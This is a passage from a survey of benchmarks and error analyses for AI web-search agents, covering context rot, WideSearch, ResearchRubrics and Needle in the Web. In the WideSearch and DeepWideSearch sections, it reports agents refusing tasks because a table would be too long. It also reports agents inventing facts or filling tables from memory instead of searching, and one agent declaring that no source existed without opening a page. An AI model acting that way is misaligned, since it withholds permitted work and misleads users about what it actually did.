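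The agent received about ten web addresses per search and then asked a tool to read particular ones. Over the 600 runs it received 98,768 addresses. For each one, the study records how many addresses were already in the context when it arrived, whether the agent ever opened it, and how many more pages the agent went on to open. The last number matters because an address that arrives near the end has fewer chances. These are the percentages of addresses that the agent opened:

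| Pages still to be opened | 5–15 already present | 30–60 | 120–250 | Over 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 6–12 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Over 25 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 14.1 |

In each row, the chance of use falls as the context fills. It rises again at the end of the last row, so the decline is slightly less uniform than the paper's text claims. In the fitted curve, the chance is proportional to b^(−0.34), where b is the number of addresses present, so each doubling of b lowers the chance by about 21%.

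The agent also favoured the addresses that had arrived most recently. When its context held 200 to 400 addresses, 22% of its choices were among the ten newest, compared with 4% expected from random choice.

The model may be losing track of older results, which is how He interprets the data, or the results that arrive late may be less useful. By then an agent may have found its evidence and be searching for minor details, or it may be repeating queries that had already failed. Preferring recent results is also sensible when the last search was for exactly what the agent now needs. The decline is real for this agent, but how much of it is error is unknown, because the study doesn't record whether the unopened pages were worth opening. The study also covers only one agent design.

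### Giving up with budget to spare

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies context rot, the loss of ability in models as their context grows. It sorts failed long searches into four kinds by how they end: the agent says it can't answer, gives an answer while admitting doubts, gives a wrong answer confidently, or reaches a limit without answering.

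On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5-397B's ended with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. None of the two models' runs reached a limit, and they averaged 28 and 22 tool calls, respectively, with up to 100 turns available. These endings were also common among failed runs on questions the same model usually solved, so the agents often stopped too soon.

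Xia and colleagues asked agents up to twice to continue after such an ending, but this had almost no effect. GLM-4.7's rate fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Agents gave up more often when their record contained more failed steps, even among runs of similar length. Hard questions also produce more failed steps, so this comparison alone can't show that the record itself causes agents to give up. Experiments that shorten the record are more informative.

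### Summarising and discarding

There are three common ways to shorten it. The agent can replace its record with a summary and carry on from that. It can delete old search results, either all at once or except for the last few rounds. Or it can hand parts of the task to sub-agents, copies that search in a context of their own and return only a short report. Xia and colleagues tested seven variants on the same BrowseComp questions, including these:

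| Method | Qwen3.5: accuracy | Tool calls | No answer | GLM-4.7: accuracy | Tool calls | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 35.0 | 22 | 0 | 33.8 | 28 | 0 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 58 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 63 | 41.6 |
| Discard old results | 44.6 | 41 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46 | 10.2 |
| Keep last three rounds, summarise when long | 48.2 | 47 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 50 | 12.8 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 57 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 66 | 42.6 |

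All the methods raised accuracy, by 10 to 19 points, but they also increased the number of tool calls, roughly doubling it or more. Xia and colleagues conclude that a shorter record helps mainly because the agent searches for longer. In many runs where the agent would have given up, it now uses all its turns and gives no answer. When they made Qwen3.5 summarise at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the share of runs ending in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer fell from 20% to 2%, the share ending without an answer rose from 16% to 38%, and accuracy barely changed (45.0% and 46.6%).

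The extra searching could help by itself, so Xia and colleagues gave it to the ordinary agent too. They ran that agent up to eight times per question, discarded the runs that ended in doubt where they could, and took the most common answer. With similar numbers of tool calls, the best method for shortening the record still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, repeated runs did as well or better. So shortening the record has some value beyond the extra searches, at least on questions where agents tend to get stuck.

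Developers now build these methods into their agents. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, reports that deleting everything except the question and a short task description raised the agent's BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 57.6%. The rationale is that an overflowing context often means the agent chose a bad plan early on, so a fresh start can lead to a better one. The agent in *GLM-5* (2026) first replaces older search results with a note that they are gone, then restarts if the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. It scored 75.9%.

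A fixed threshold may reset the agent just as it is making progress. *Traverse* (2026) instead lets the agent reset whenever it judges that the search has stalled. After every tool call, the agent receives a count of the tokens it has used. Before resetting, it must fill in a structured summary, which it can consult later.

A reset helps only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of finding the evidence. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that resets helped less on LoHoSearch, where each clue leaves more candidates.

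### Errors in the search records

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, read the records for all these faults at once. Two models, MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini, attempted about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5 then compared each run with the correct answer and assigned it a main error. The results for two of the benchmarks, in numbers of runs, were:

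| Main error | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, xbench | GPT-5-mini, xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |
| Vague or repetitive queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on excerpts without opening pages | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored useful evidence it had retrieved | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Stopped too soon | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Followed an irrelevant trail | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

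On BrowseComp, poor queries were the most common error for both MiroThinker and GPT-5-mini. Queries were rarely the problem on xbench-DeepSearch, a set of easier Chinese questions. There, MiroThinker most often failed by ignoring evidence, and GPT-5-mini by stopping early.

The counts are rough. MiroThinker's BrowseComp column adds up to 106 for only 100 questions, and the judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, omit two of the categories in the results. GPT-5-mini also answered 41 of the xbench questions correctly, although the judge marked only 19 of its runs as free of error. At least 16 of the 75 runs that "stopped too soon" must therefore have ended with the right answer. In those runs, the model either had enough evidence to answer, though less than the judge required, or guessed correctly.

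Agents leave some pages unread because websites block them. On BrowseComp, this happened to MiroThinker in 392 of its 4,666 steps. Yu and colleagues count these steps separately as system errors, along with cases where the model pasted a web address into the search engine instead of opening it. Page-reading faults also affect results on *Needle in the Web*.

### Which stage matters most

On BrowseComp-style questions, failure to find the evidence is the largest cause of wrong answers when agents see only a few results per search. The experiments with different retrievers, the labelled documents and Yu and colleagues' error counts all support this. Liu and Zhu found the same on the open web, where retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors when four of their agents attempted 200 BrowseComp questions. That share isn't directly comparable with the one for BrowseComp-Plus, because a language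 model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts in total, which is a stricter test than finding one good document.

When the retriever returns long lists that contain nearly all the evidence, as in Pi-Serini, the agent loses evidence mainly when choosing which documents to read. An agent like Kimi K2.6 has more trouble using what it has read. It finds most of the evidence and still gets many of those questions wrong. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by less than one point in accuracy, but most of Kimi's errors came after it had found a document sufficient to answer the question, while most of DeepSeek's came because it never found one.

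Whether an agent stops too soon depends more on the model and the state of its record than on the benchmark. GPT-5-mini often stopped too soon on all four of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks, while MiroThinker seldom did except on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Stopping too soon is also hard to separate from failed retrieval, since an agent that gives up after 25 fruitless searches has done both. If its queries are aimed at the wrong country, allowing it more searches will mostly produce more queries about that country.

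## Collecting and combining many facts

An agent can answer a BrowseComp question correctly without finding all the evidence for it, but a table or report is incomplete if any fact is missing. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who wants the minimum grade average for a master's programme in civil engineering at each Ivy League university and each member of Australia's Group of Eight. Finding the figure for one university is easy, but the agent has to find all sixteen without skipping a university, confusing two programmes or treating American and Australian grades as if they used the same scale.

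Overlooking a university does more damage than getting one figure wrong, because the agent misses every fact about that university instead of spoiling a single entry. An agent may also collect good facts and combine them badly, for instance by taking one column from this year's admission rules and another from last year's.

### Scoring by cell, row and table

Wong and colleagues grade tables in three ways. The strictest is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's table matches the reference table completely. The other two measures give partial credit, by row or by cell. Both use F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, applied here to the table's entries:

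F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A row counts as correct only if every cell in it is right.

Suppose the reference table has 20 rows of five cells. One agent returns 16 rows, all correct, and misses the other four. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%, so its F1 is 89% by cell and by row. Another agent returns all 20 rows but gets one cell wrong in each. Its F1 is 80% by cell and zero by row, and neither agent's table is perfect.

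The gap between the measures grows with the size of the table. These are the chances of a perfect row and a perfect table if the agent gets each cell right with the same probability, whatever happens in the others:

| Accuracy per cell | Row of 5 cells | Table of 100 cells | Table of 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
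| 90% | 59% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The chance of getting the whole table right is again pⁿ, with n now counting cells instead of hops. Unlike a wrong hop, a wrong cell usually doesn't cause other errors. It makes the whole table count as wrong only because the scoring rule requires every cell to be correct.

Real errors also tend to cluster. If an agent makes ten errors in one 100-cell table and none in the next nine, its accuracy is still 99% per cell, but 90% of its tables are perfect, compared with the 37% expected if errors were independent. Calculating one score from another therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

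### WideSearch

Wong and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, adapted 200 tasks from real users' requests, half in English and half in Chinese. Annotators searched the web and compiled a reference table for each task. The team discarded a task if any model could answer it completely from memory, or if the annotator needed less than ten minutes or fewer than ten pages. In a sample of 100 tasks, people averaged 2.3 hours and 44 pages per task.

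One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. The average table has 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese ones.

The agents had a search engine and a page reader. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a main agent divided it among sub-agents. The table shows some of the first scores, published in 2025. The scores for AI systems are averages over four attempts.

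| System | F1 by cell | F1 by row | Perfect tables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 52.6 | 34.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o3, with sub-agents | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 57.9 | 31.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with sub-agents | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2, one agent | 54.4 | 29.7 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2, with sub-agents | 61.2 | 36.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 41.3 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
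| People working alone | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Working as a single agent, Kimi K2 had a slightly higher cell score than o3, but o3 produced four times as many perfect tables. The agents' errors also clearly cluster. If errors were independent, tables this large with cell scores below 65% would almost never be perfect.

Agents lost points mostly by leaving things out. Recall was well below precision in every part of the benchmark. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to split a request into a complete set of searches, or gave up on an item after one failed search. Agents also misread pages and filled gaps with invented facts, and some refused the task because the table would be too long.

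Sub-agents raised the cell score of all seven models tested by 3 to 7 points. Runs with sub-agents also made roughly two to four times as many searches, so the gain may come from the extra searching as much as from the division of labour.

The human scores come from ten people who each did two tasks with any tools they liked, including AI assistants. Four of their 20 tables were perfect, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Wong and colleagues also state that several people who check one another's work can reach nearly 100%. But the researchers made the reference tables in much the same way, so close agreement with those tables is unsurprising.

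In a further experiment, Kimi K2 attempted each task up to 128 times. Its best attempt at each task had an average score of close to 80 by cell, yet it produced a perfect table at least once on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Wong and colleagues conclude that completeness is the obstacle and that single facts are not hard to find. This is probably right for most cells. But the researchers used the reference table to pick the best attempt, so the scores overstate how well the agent would do in ordinary use, where it has no such table.

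The share of perfect tables is also the measure most sensitive to grading errors. A grader with a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct cell would fail 63% of perfect 1,000-cell tables. The automatic grader agreed with human graders 98% of the time, which is good enough for scoring cells but leaves some doubt about a success rate of 5%.

### WideSearch scores in 2026

Later scores look far higher. The October 2026 version of *FORT-Searcher* gives 81.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, 80.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 78.3 for Kimi-K3 and 61.9 for GLM-5.3. These figures are most likely F1 by cell rather than the share of perfect tables, so they shouldn't be read as a rise from 5% to 82%. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scores 53.3 on the same scale, which is hard to believe as a share of perfect tables when people working alone managed 20%.

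If so, the best agents have gone from about 60 to about 80 in a year and now fill in roughly as much of a table as one person did in the original test. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how many tables are perfect. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents to divide such work, avoids the confusion by reporting cell scores, row scores and success rates separately.

### Depth and breadth together

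In most WideSearch tasks, the agent knows from the start what the table is about. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to work that out first. Its 220 questions adapt existing benchmarks in two ways. Eighty-five start from a hard search question with a single answer and ask for a table about that answer. For example, one describes a Chinese athlete without naming him. The agent must work out that he is the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his matches from 2010 to 2020, with tournaments, opponents and scores. The other 135 are WideSearch tasks with the subject's name replaced by a puzzle.

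The best system was WebSailor, Alibaba's search agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 32.9 by cell and 16.9 by row, and 2.39% of its tables were perfect, or about five out of 220. The two kinds of question gave very different results, averaged here over leading models with and without search tools:

| Source of the question | Subject identified (%) | F1 by cell | F1 by row | Perfect tables (%) |
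|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch task with a hidden subject | 88.8 | 34.8 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Hard search question with a table added | 33.3 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

An agent that picks the wrong athlete fills the whole table with the wrong matches. If tables about the wrong subject score zero, tables about the right one average about 39 by cell in the upper row (34.8 / 0.888) and 27 in the lower (9.0 / 0.333). The gap between the two kinds of question then shrinks from almost fourfold to less than one and a half times. Most of the gap seems to come from misidentifying the hidden subject, which is only one fact among hundreds.

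Search tools helped less than one might expect. WebSailor raised the share of subjects that GPT-5 identified from 58% to 74%, but raised GPT-5's cell score only from 21.7 to 26.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a cell score of 32.1 without searching, almost the same as the best agent's. This was possible because WideSearch removed only tasks that a model could answer completely from memory, so a model that remembered half a table could still score well by cell.

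The benchmark tests record-keeping as well as search, so some of the agents' failures had little to do with finding facts. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 24% of cases because they wrote a malformed table, called a tool incorrectly or left the task unfinished. About a quarter of all cases overflowed the model's memory. Lan and colleagues also saw some agents return an empty table after a tool error, and others identify the subject correctly but then fill in the table from memory without searching.

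### Comparison tables from scientific papers

Tang and colleagues based SciExplore's 18 table-building tasks on comparison tables in review articles. An agent might have to list studies that applied a weak electric current to a particular brain region and give each study's sample size, number of sessions and current strength. The results below are all recall scores, which don't penalize extra rows, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above.

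| System | Required row entries found (%) | Cells correct (%) | Rows fully correct (%) | Tables in the right format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 30.04 | 30.14 | 18.59 | 88.89 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 29.84 | 15.61 | 7.35 | 55.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 21.42 | 23.53 | 11.49 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro without search | 19.05 | 16.23 | 7.29 | 100 |

Even the best system missed about 70% of the row entries, such as the studies themselves, and more careful reading could not have filled in those rows. The missing rows probably account for most of its missing cells. The exact proportion is uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro with search got a higher share of cells right than of row entries, so Tang and colleagues must have counted or averaged the two differently.

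Gemini Deep Research found almost as many row entries as OpenAI's system but only half as many correct cells. It returned a properly formatted table in 10 of the 18 tasks and tended to write a report instead. With search, Gemini 3 Pro found only two percentage points more of the row entries than it could recall from memory.

Agents made errors when combining facts even when they had the right paper open. One agent entered a sample size of 20 from a paper's abstract, although only 18 people had finished the experiment, according to the body of the paper. Another agent was asked for a table with five named columns and returned one with three.

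### Written reports

A report has no fixed rows or columns, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good report should meet. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people with a strong scientific or technical background write 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. Each criterion has a weight. Desirable features count for up to 5 points and serious faults for as little as −5. A language model judges whether the report meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is

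the sum of weight × judgement over all criteria / the sum of the positive weights

If a report fully meets a criterion worth 5 points, partly meets one worth 3 and has a fault worth −2, it scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or 56%.

The researchers also rated every request on three axes:

| Axis | Lowest level | Highest level | Requests at low, middle and high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual breadth | one topic or main source | more than five sources, or unrelated fields | 36, 52, 13 |
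| Logical nesting | one step | four or more steps that depend on earlier ones | 19, 46, 36 |
| Exploration | fully specified | three or more important points left open | 29, 55, 17 |

Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% overall, OpenAI Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity Deep Research 56.6%. Without credit for partly met criteria, the scores were 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. These stricter scores are more reliable, because the automatic judge's verdicts matched people's much better when there were only two options.

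At most levels of the three axes, Gemini scored roughly 65% to 70%, OpenAI 60% to 65% and Perplexity about 50%. Sharma and colleagues report that scores fell steadily as logical nesting increased and less steeply as breadth increased, but they describe no such trend for exploration. They also report a "universal performance collapse" beyond four dependent steps, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's fairly even scores. The comparison between the axes is tentative because only 13 requests have high breadth and the deeply nested requests are also longer.

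The scoring partly explains why breadth does so little harm here, even though agents do so badly on large tables. A report that meets two thirds of its criteria gets about two thirds of the marks. If it had to meet all of 26 independent criteria to pass, with a 68% chance of meeting each, it would pass about once in 23,000 attempts.

Of the unmet criteria, 45% to 50% concerned either unstated requirements, such as mentioning a treatment's side effects, or connecting information from different sources. Unstated requirements are also among the most common criteria in the rubrics, which partly explains their share of the failures.

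DeepResearch Bench II, a later benchmark, scores finding facts separately from using them. According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), it has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, divided into information recall, analysis and presentation. A report can therefore do well on recall but lose marks for analysis if it draws poor conclusions from the facts it found.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives its criteria from trees of related facts in Wikipedia and measures how many main branches a report covers (breadth) and how far it follows them (depth). The overall score is the geometric mean, the square root of breadth × depth, so an agent can't fully make up for shallow coverage by adding topics. An agent with 80% for breadth and 40% for depth would get 57% rather than the ordinary average of 60%. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%.

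### Incomplete answer lists

All these scores are reliable only if the reference answer is complete. Wu and colleagues, whose VERITAS questions avoid this problem, argue that nobody can know whether a large, open-ended list is complete. They asked people to find out whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that there was no show, and another found a short series. A more systematic search found several series with many more episodes.

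The scoring rule determines how much an incomplete reference list distorts scores. Suppose 120 items exist and the annotators found 100 of them. An agent that returns the same 100 gets a perfect score. An agent that finds all 120 has a precision of 100/120, or 83%, and an F1 of 91%, and its table counts as a failure. A benchmark that measures only recall gives both agents 100%, but it also gives 100% to an agent that adds a thousand wrong entries to the correct ones.

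This could explain some of the imperfect tables in WideSearch, but not the agents' low recall, because recall depends only on items the annotators found, and the agents missed many of those. Wong and colleagues chose tasks with stable, checkable answers, such as the members of a university group, where a complete list is realistic. They revised a task when their automatic grader and human graders disagreed about a sample answer, but that step tests the grader and wouldn't necessarily reveal an item that everyone had overlooked.

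The objection is stronger for SciExplore's tables and for the reports. A review article compares a selection of studies, and an agent that makes a different but equally sensible selection will miss some of the required rows. A report on a broad subject can also be good without following the branches that Huang and colleagues drew from Wikipedia. In both cases, a low score may partly measure disagreement with the reference rather than failure to find the facts.

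For ordinary tables, graders could check every extra entry against its source before marking it wrong. This would avoid penalizing correct entries, but it would take much more work and still wouldn't reveal items that neither the annotators nor the agents had found.

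## Searching from a vague description

The tasks in WideSearch and SciExplore specify what the agent has to collect. Someone who half remembers an article can't be that precise, and may know only that it was about scientists extracting proteins from something very old. *Needle in the Web* (Wang et al., December 2025) has 663 such queries, each made up of three vague statements. The researchers call this exploratory search, although each query has a target page chosen in advance.

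### From an article to a query

The researchers took 30 to 35 articles from each of seven websites: the computer science section of arXiv (a server for research papers), the Open Library of Humanities, Wikipedia, CNN, Lonely Planet (travel), Pitchfork (music), and PetaPixel (photography). They used only the abstract and introduction of research papers because whole papers were too long for their method.

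A language model lists the factual claims in an article as short sentences that make sense on their own. An embedding model then measures how similar each claim is in meaning to the whole article, and a program ranks the claims from most to least similar. Claims about the main subject should come first and side remarks last. An easy query uses the three highest-ranked claims, a medium query uses three from the middle, and a hard query uses the three lowest.

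Next, a language model masks one central element of each claim, such as a name or a process (masked as "in a certain way"). The hidden element must not appear in the other two claims, because that would reveal it. Another check confirms that the article mentions all three masked statements. The researchers then removed queries that were ambiguous, inaccurate or impossible to verify, which left 222 easy, 229 medium and 212 hard ones.

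Most articles supply one query of each grade, so the three grades cover nearly the same subjects and websites. They can therefore be compared much more cleanly than short and long chains, where the longer questions often differed in other ways too.

### The rhino tooth

The example of the reader with the half-remembered article comes from Wang and colleagues. In a 2025 CNN article, *Scientists recover proteins from a 24 million-year-old rhino fossil. Are dinosaurs next?*, Hunt reported that researchers had recovered proteins from a fossilised tooth found in the Canadian Arctic. Most of the article is about the tooth, but it also covers fossils from Kenya, an earlier study of a dinosaur eggshell, and the chances of finding dinosaur proteins.

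The table shows how the method might treat six of its claims. The selection is only an illustration, since the real ranking depends on the embedding model.

| Position | Claim | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Scientists recovered proteins from a fossilised rhinoceros tooth. | Scientists recovered proteins from the fossilised tooth of a certain animal. |
| Central | The tooth came from the Canadian Arctic. | The tooth came from a certain region. |
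| Central | The tooth is 24 million years old. | The tooth is many millions of years old. |
| Peripheral | Researchers detected amino acids in a titanosaur eggshell. | Researchers detected amino acids in the eggshell of a certain animal. |
| Peripheral | Dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago. | Dinosaurs went extinct at a certain time. |
| Peripheral | Most dinosaur fossils date from a period without ice caps. | Most dinosaur fossils date from a period with a certain climate. |

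The first three masked statements would make an easy query. A search for proteins in a fossilised tooth millions of years old should bring up reports of the discovery, and the agent then has to choose among them.

The last three clues would make a hard question because none of them mentions a rhinoceros, a tooth or even a protein. If the agent searches for them as written, it will mostly find pages about eggshells, extinction and prehistoric climates. It has to work out what sort of article would mention all three, perhaps one about whether proteins can survive in dinosaur fossils, and search for that instead.

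### When a page counts as an answer

Wang and colleagues define a correct page in two steps. Let C(d) be the set of claims in a document d, and let t be one of the masked statements. The document "mentions" t if at least one of its claims entails t:

d mentions t if and only if there is a claim c in C(d) such that c ⇒ t

Here c ⇒ t means that people who read c would typically infer that t is most likely true, using only common background knowledge. A document satisfies a query if it mentions all three statements.

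Under this definition, Hunt's sentence about the rhinoceros tooth entails that scientists recovered proteins from the fossilised tooth of a certain animal. A page that reported only the eggshell study would not entail this, because that study found amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but no identifiable protein sequence. Masking a claim always weakens it, so every page that mentions the original also mentions the masked version, and the target stays among the candidates even if masking adds others.

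Three weak statements can together identify a single page. Suppose each matches one in a thousand of ten million pages, or 10,000 pages. If the statements were unrelated, the expected number of pages matching all three by chance would be 10,000,000 × 0.001³, or 0.01. But statements from the same article are usually related. A page that contains one central fact about the tooth probably contains the other two, so the actual number of matches can be much higher.

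To grade an answer, a program fetches the page the agent chose, and a language model judges whether the page mentions the three masked statements. If any is missing, the answer is wrong. If all three are present, the answer is correct, and the judge then checks the page for the three original claims. The answer is labeled a "ground-truth match" if the page contains them and a "criteria match" if it doesn't.

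The researchers rejected the simpler method of comparing web addresses because the same article often appears at several addresses. For example, two American television stations, KEYT and KTVZ, both carry Hunt's article on their websites.

Other reports of the find show how the two labels work. Scientific American's *Ancient Tooth Proteins Rewrite the Rhino Family Tree* describes proteins from a rhinoceros relative found on an island in Canada's High Arctic, but gives its age as 23 million years. It fits all three central statements in the table once they are masked, but contradicts one of the original claims, so it should be a criteria match. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Recover Ancient Proteins From Animal Teeth* gives 24 million years, so it would probably be a ground-truth match, even though it is a different article from a different publisher.

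The judge's instructions are stricter than the definition because they require the page to mention the information "explicitly", whereas the definition also allows information a reader would infer. Some valid pages may therefore fail. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on language models as judges but report no comparison with human graders on their own queries.

### Six systems and the experts

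Three of the six systems tested were commercial and used their own search tools: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The other three, Search-R1, DeepResearcher and CognitiveKernel-Pro, are open-source agents running on models their developers trained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
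| Perplexity Sonar | 33.18 | 53.60 | 31.44 | 13.68 |
| GPT-4o | 32.88 | 58.56 | 27.07 | 12.26 |
| DeepResearcher | 32.88 | 57.66 | 27.51 | 12.74 |
| Search-R1 | 30.77 | 50.90 | 30.57 | 9.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.17 | 46.40 | 30.13 | 13.21 |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 12.37 | 16.67 | 12.66 | 7.55 |

Every system did worse at each step from easy to hard. GPT-4o fell from 58.56% to 12.26%, or from 130 correct answers to 26. The decline is too large and regular to be chance. But the order of the first five systems means little, because only 20 correct answers out of 663 separate Sonar from Gemini.

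Experts in the relevant fields also tried 84 of the queries, spread evenly over the websites and difficulty grades, with 15 minutes for each. They solved 85.7% of the easy queries and 78.6% of both the medium and hard ones (24, 22 and 22 successes, if each grade had 28 queries). Successful searches took an average of 5 minutes 27 seconds on easy queries, 5 minutes 29 seconds on medium ones and 6 minutes 41 seconds on hard ones. Most of the hard queries are therefore solvable, though the samples are too small to show precisely how much difficulty affects people's performance.

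### Differences between websites

Accuracy varied widely by website. The percentages below combine all six systems. Pitchfork and PetaPixel share a row because the published scores imply different numbers of queries for the commercial and open-source systems, as would happen if the two websites were swapped for one group.

| Source of the article | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 68 | 42 | 10 |
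| Open Library of Humanities | 61 | 38 | 15 |
| Pitchfork and PetaPixel | 44 | 28 | 14 |
| arXiv | 44 | 30 | 11 |
| CNN | 41 | 15 | 9 |
| Lonely Planet | 29 | 7 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues note that most agents did better on academic sources, which they define to include Wikipedia, and suggest that those pages have a more consistent structure and less irrelevant content. This advantage nearly disappeared on hard queries. Agents scored 57% on the academic sources combined and 40% on the others for easy queries, 37% and 19% for medium ones, and 12% and 11% for hard ones.

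Clutter alone doesn't explain why the lead disappears when the clues are peripheral, because the pages are just as cluttered then. Clutter may matter only once an agent has reached the right page, which seldom happened on hard queries. Another possibility is that the main claims of a research paper or an encyclopedia entry contain distinctive terms, while those of a travel article resemble the claims in thousands of others. Peripheral clues would remove that advantage.

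The systems also did well on different sites. Sonar outscored GPT-4o on easy arXiv queries, 76% to 52%, but trailed it on easy queries from Pitchfork and PetaPixel, 37% to 63%. Search-R1 solved 76% of the easy queries from the Open Library of Humanities but only 15% of those from arXiv. The queries for both sites came from the same method, so a fault in Search-R1's tools probably caused at least part of that gap.

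### What went wrong in the searches

All three open-source agents often received an empty page or an error message when loading websites, even popular ones such as CNN and arXiv. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher fetched pages with basic Python libraries, and CognitiveKernel-Pro used Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these failures explain some of the differences between systems.

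Agents also treated search excerpts as if they were whole pages. Search-R1 divides each page into pieces and shows the model only those that overlap with the search engine's excerpt. This is enough when one sentence contains the answer, but the three statements in a query may come from three different parts of an article. Search-R1 sometimes had the right page in its results and still did not return it. Similar cases appear in the records from Sonar.

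After finding pages that matched some of the statements, agents also made the mistake of trying to narrow them down with another search. Each new search covers the whole web again, so the results were mostly unrelated. Some agents pasted all three statements into the search box, which didn't help either. Pasting had worked in *PhantomEnvironments* only because of rare attributes, and masked statements seldom contain anything as distinctive.

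The published records for one medium query show several of these faults. The agents had to find a page mentioning that GPT-5 had reached "a certain percentage" in detecting abnormalities on CMMD, a collection of mammograms (breast X-rays). The page also had to mention that skill in reading mammograms varies even among certain people, and that certain models extend advances in AI for medical imaging.

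Search-R1 first pasted all three statements into the search engine and got general articles about AI in medicine. It then searched for the first statement alone, and the top result was a write-up of research on GPT-5 and mammograms. It noted that it had found a page for the first statement, then searched for separate pages for the other two. It didn't open any of the pages. Finally, it searched for "No source found", the phrase it was supposed to use if it gave up.

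CognitiveKernel-Pro ran one search and wrote a short program to test whether four exact phrases, such as "AI for medical imaging", appeared in the results. When the test failed, it reported that no source existed, without having opened a page. Wang and colleagues saw the agent use such tests often and blame them for its especially low score. The queries contain rewritten claims, so a test for their exact wording will usually fail even on the right page.

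DeepResearcher split the query into three short searches, opened both the write-up and the abstract of a paper on GPT-5 and mammograms, and returned the write-up. According to the summaries it received, the paper gives GPT-5's detection rate on CMMD as 32.3%, while the write-up gives 66.0%. Earlier search results suggest that 66.0% was the highest rate on any of several datasets, so the write-up's summary was probably wrong. Checking the results against the query couldn't reveal the conflict, because the query mentions only "a certain percentage", which fits either figure.

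These records show how a search can go wrong, but the researchers don't count how often each fault occurred. They also had to adapt some of the agents. Search-R1's search module didn't originally return web addresses, and DeepResearcher's standing instructions told it to answer in words, numbers or a phrase, although the query required a web address. These agents may have struggled partly because the form of answer was unfamiliar.

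### What changes between easy and hard

Wang and colleagues make queries harder by using claims that are further from the main subject of the article. They describe this as adjusting the "fuzziness" of a query, but their instructions tell the model to hide one element of each claim whether the query is easy, medium or hard. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that agents have trouble with peripheral clues, and doesn't measure the effect of vaguer wording.

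The masking also leaves some queries much less vague than others. The mammogram query hides only a percentage that a searcher doesn't need, and still contains "GPT-5" and "CMMD", which together point to few pages. To measure vagueness, the researchers could have masked one, two or three elements in each of the same three claims and compared these versions with the originals.

Ranking the claims with an embedding model creates another problem. The hard queries use the claims furthest from the target article, and retrievers based on embeddings rank documents by the same kind of closeness. A retriever that used the same embedding model and represented each article as a single list of numbers would tend to rank the target lower for a hard query than for an easy one. The grade could then partly measure a retriever weakness that the researchers had built into the queries.

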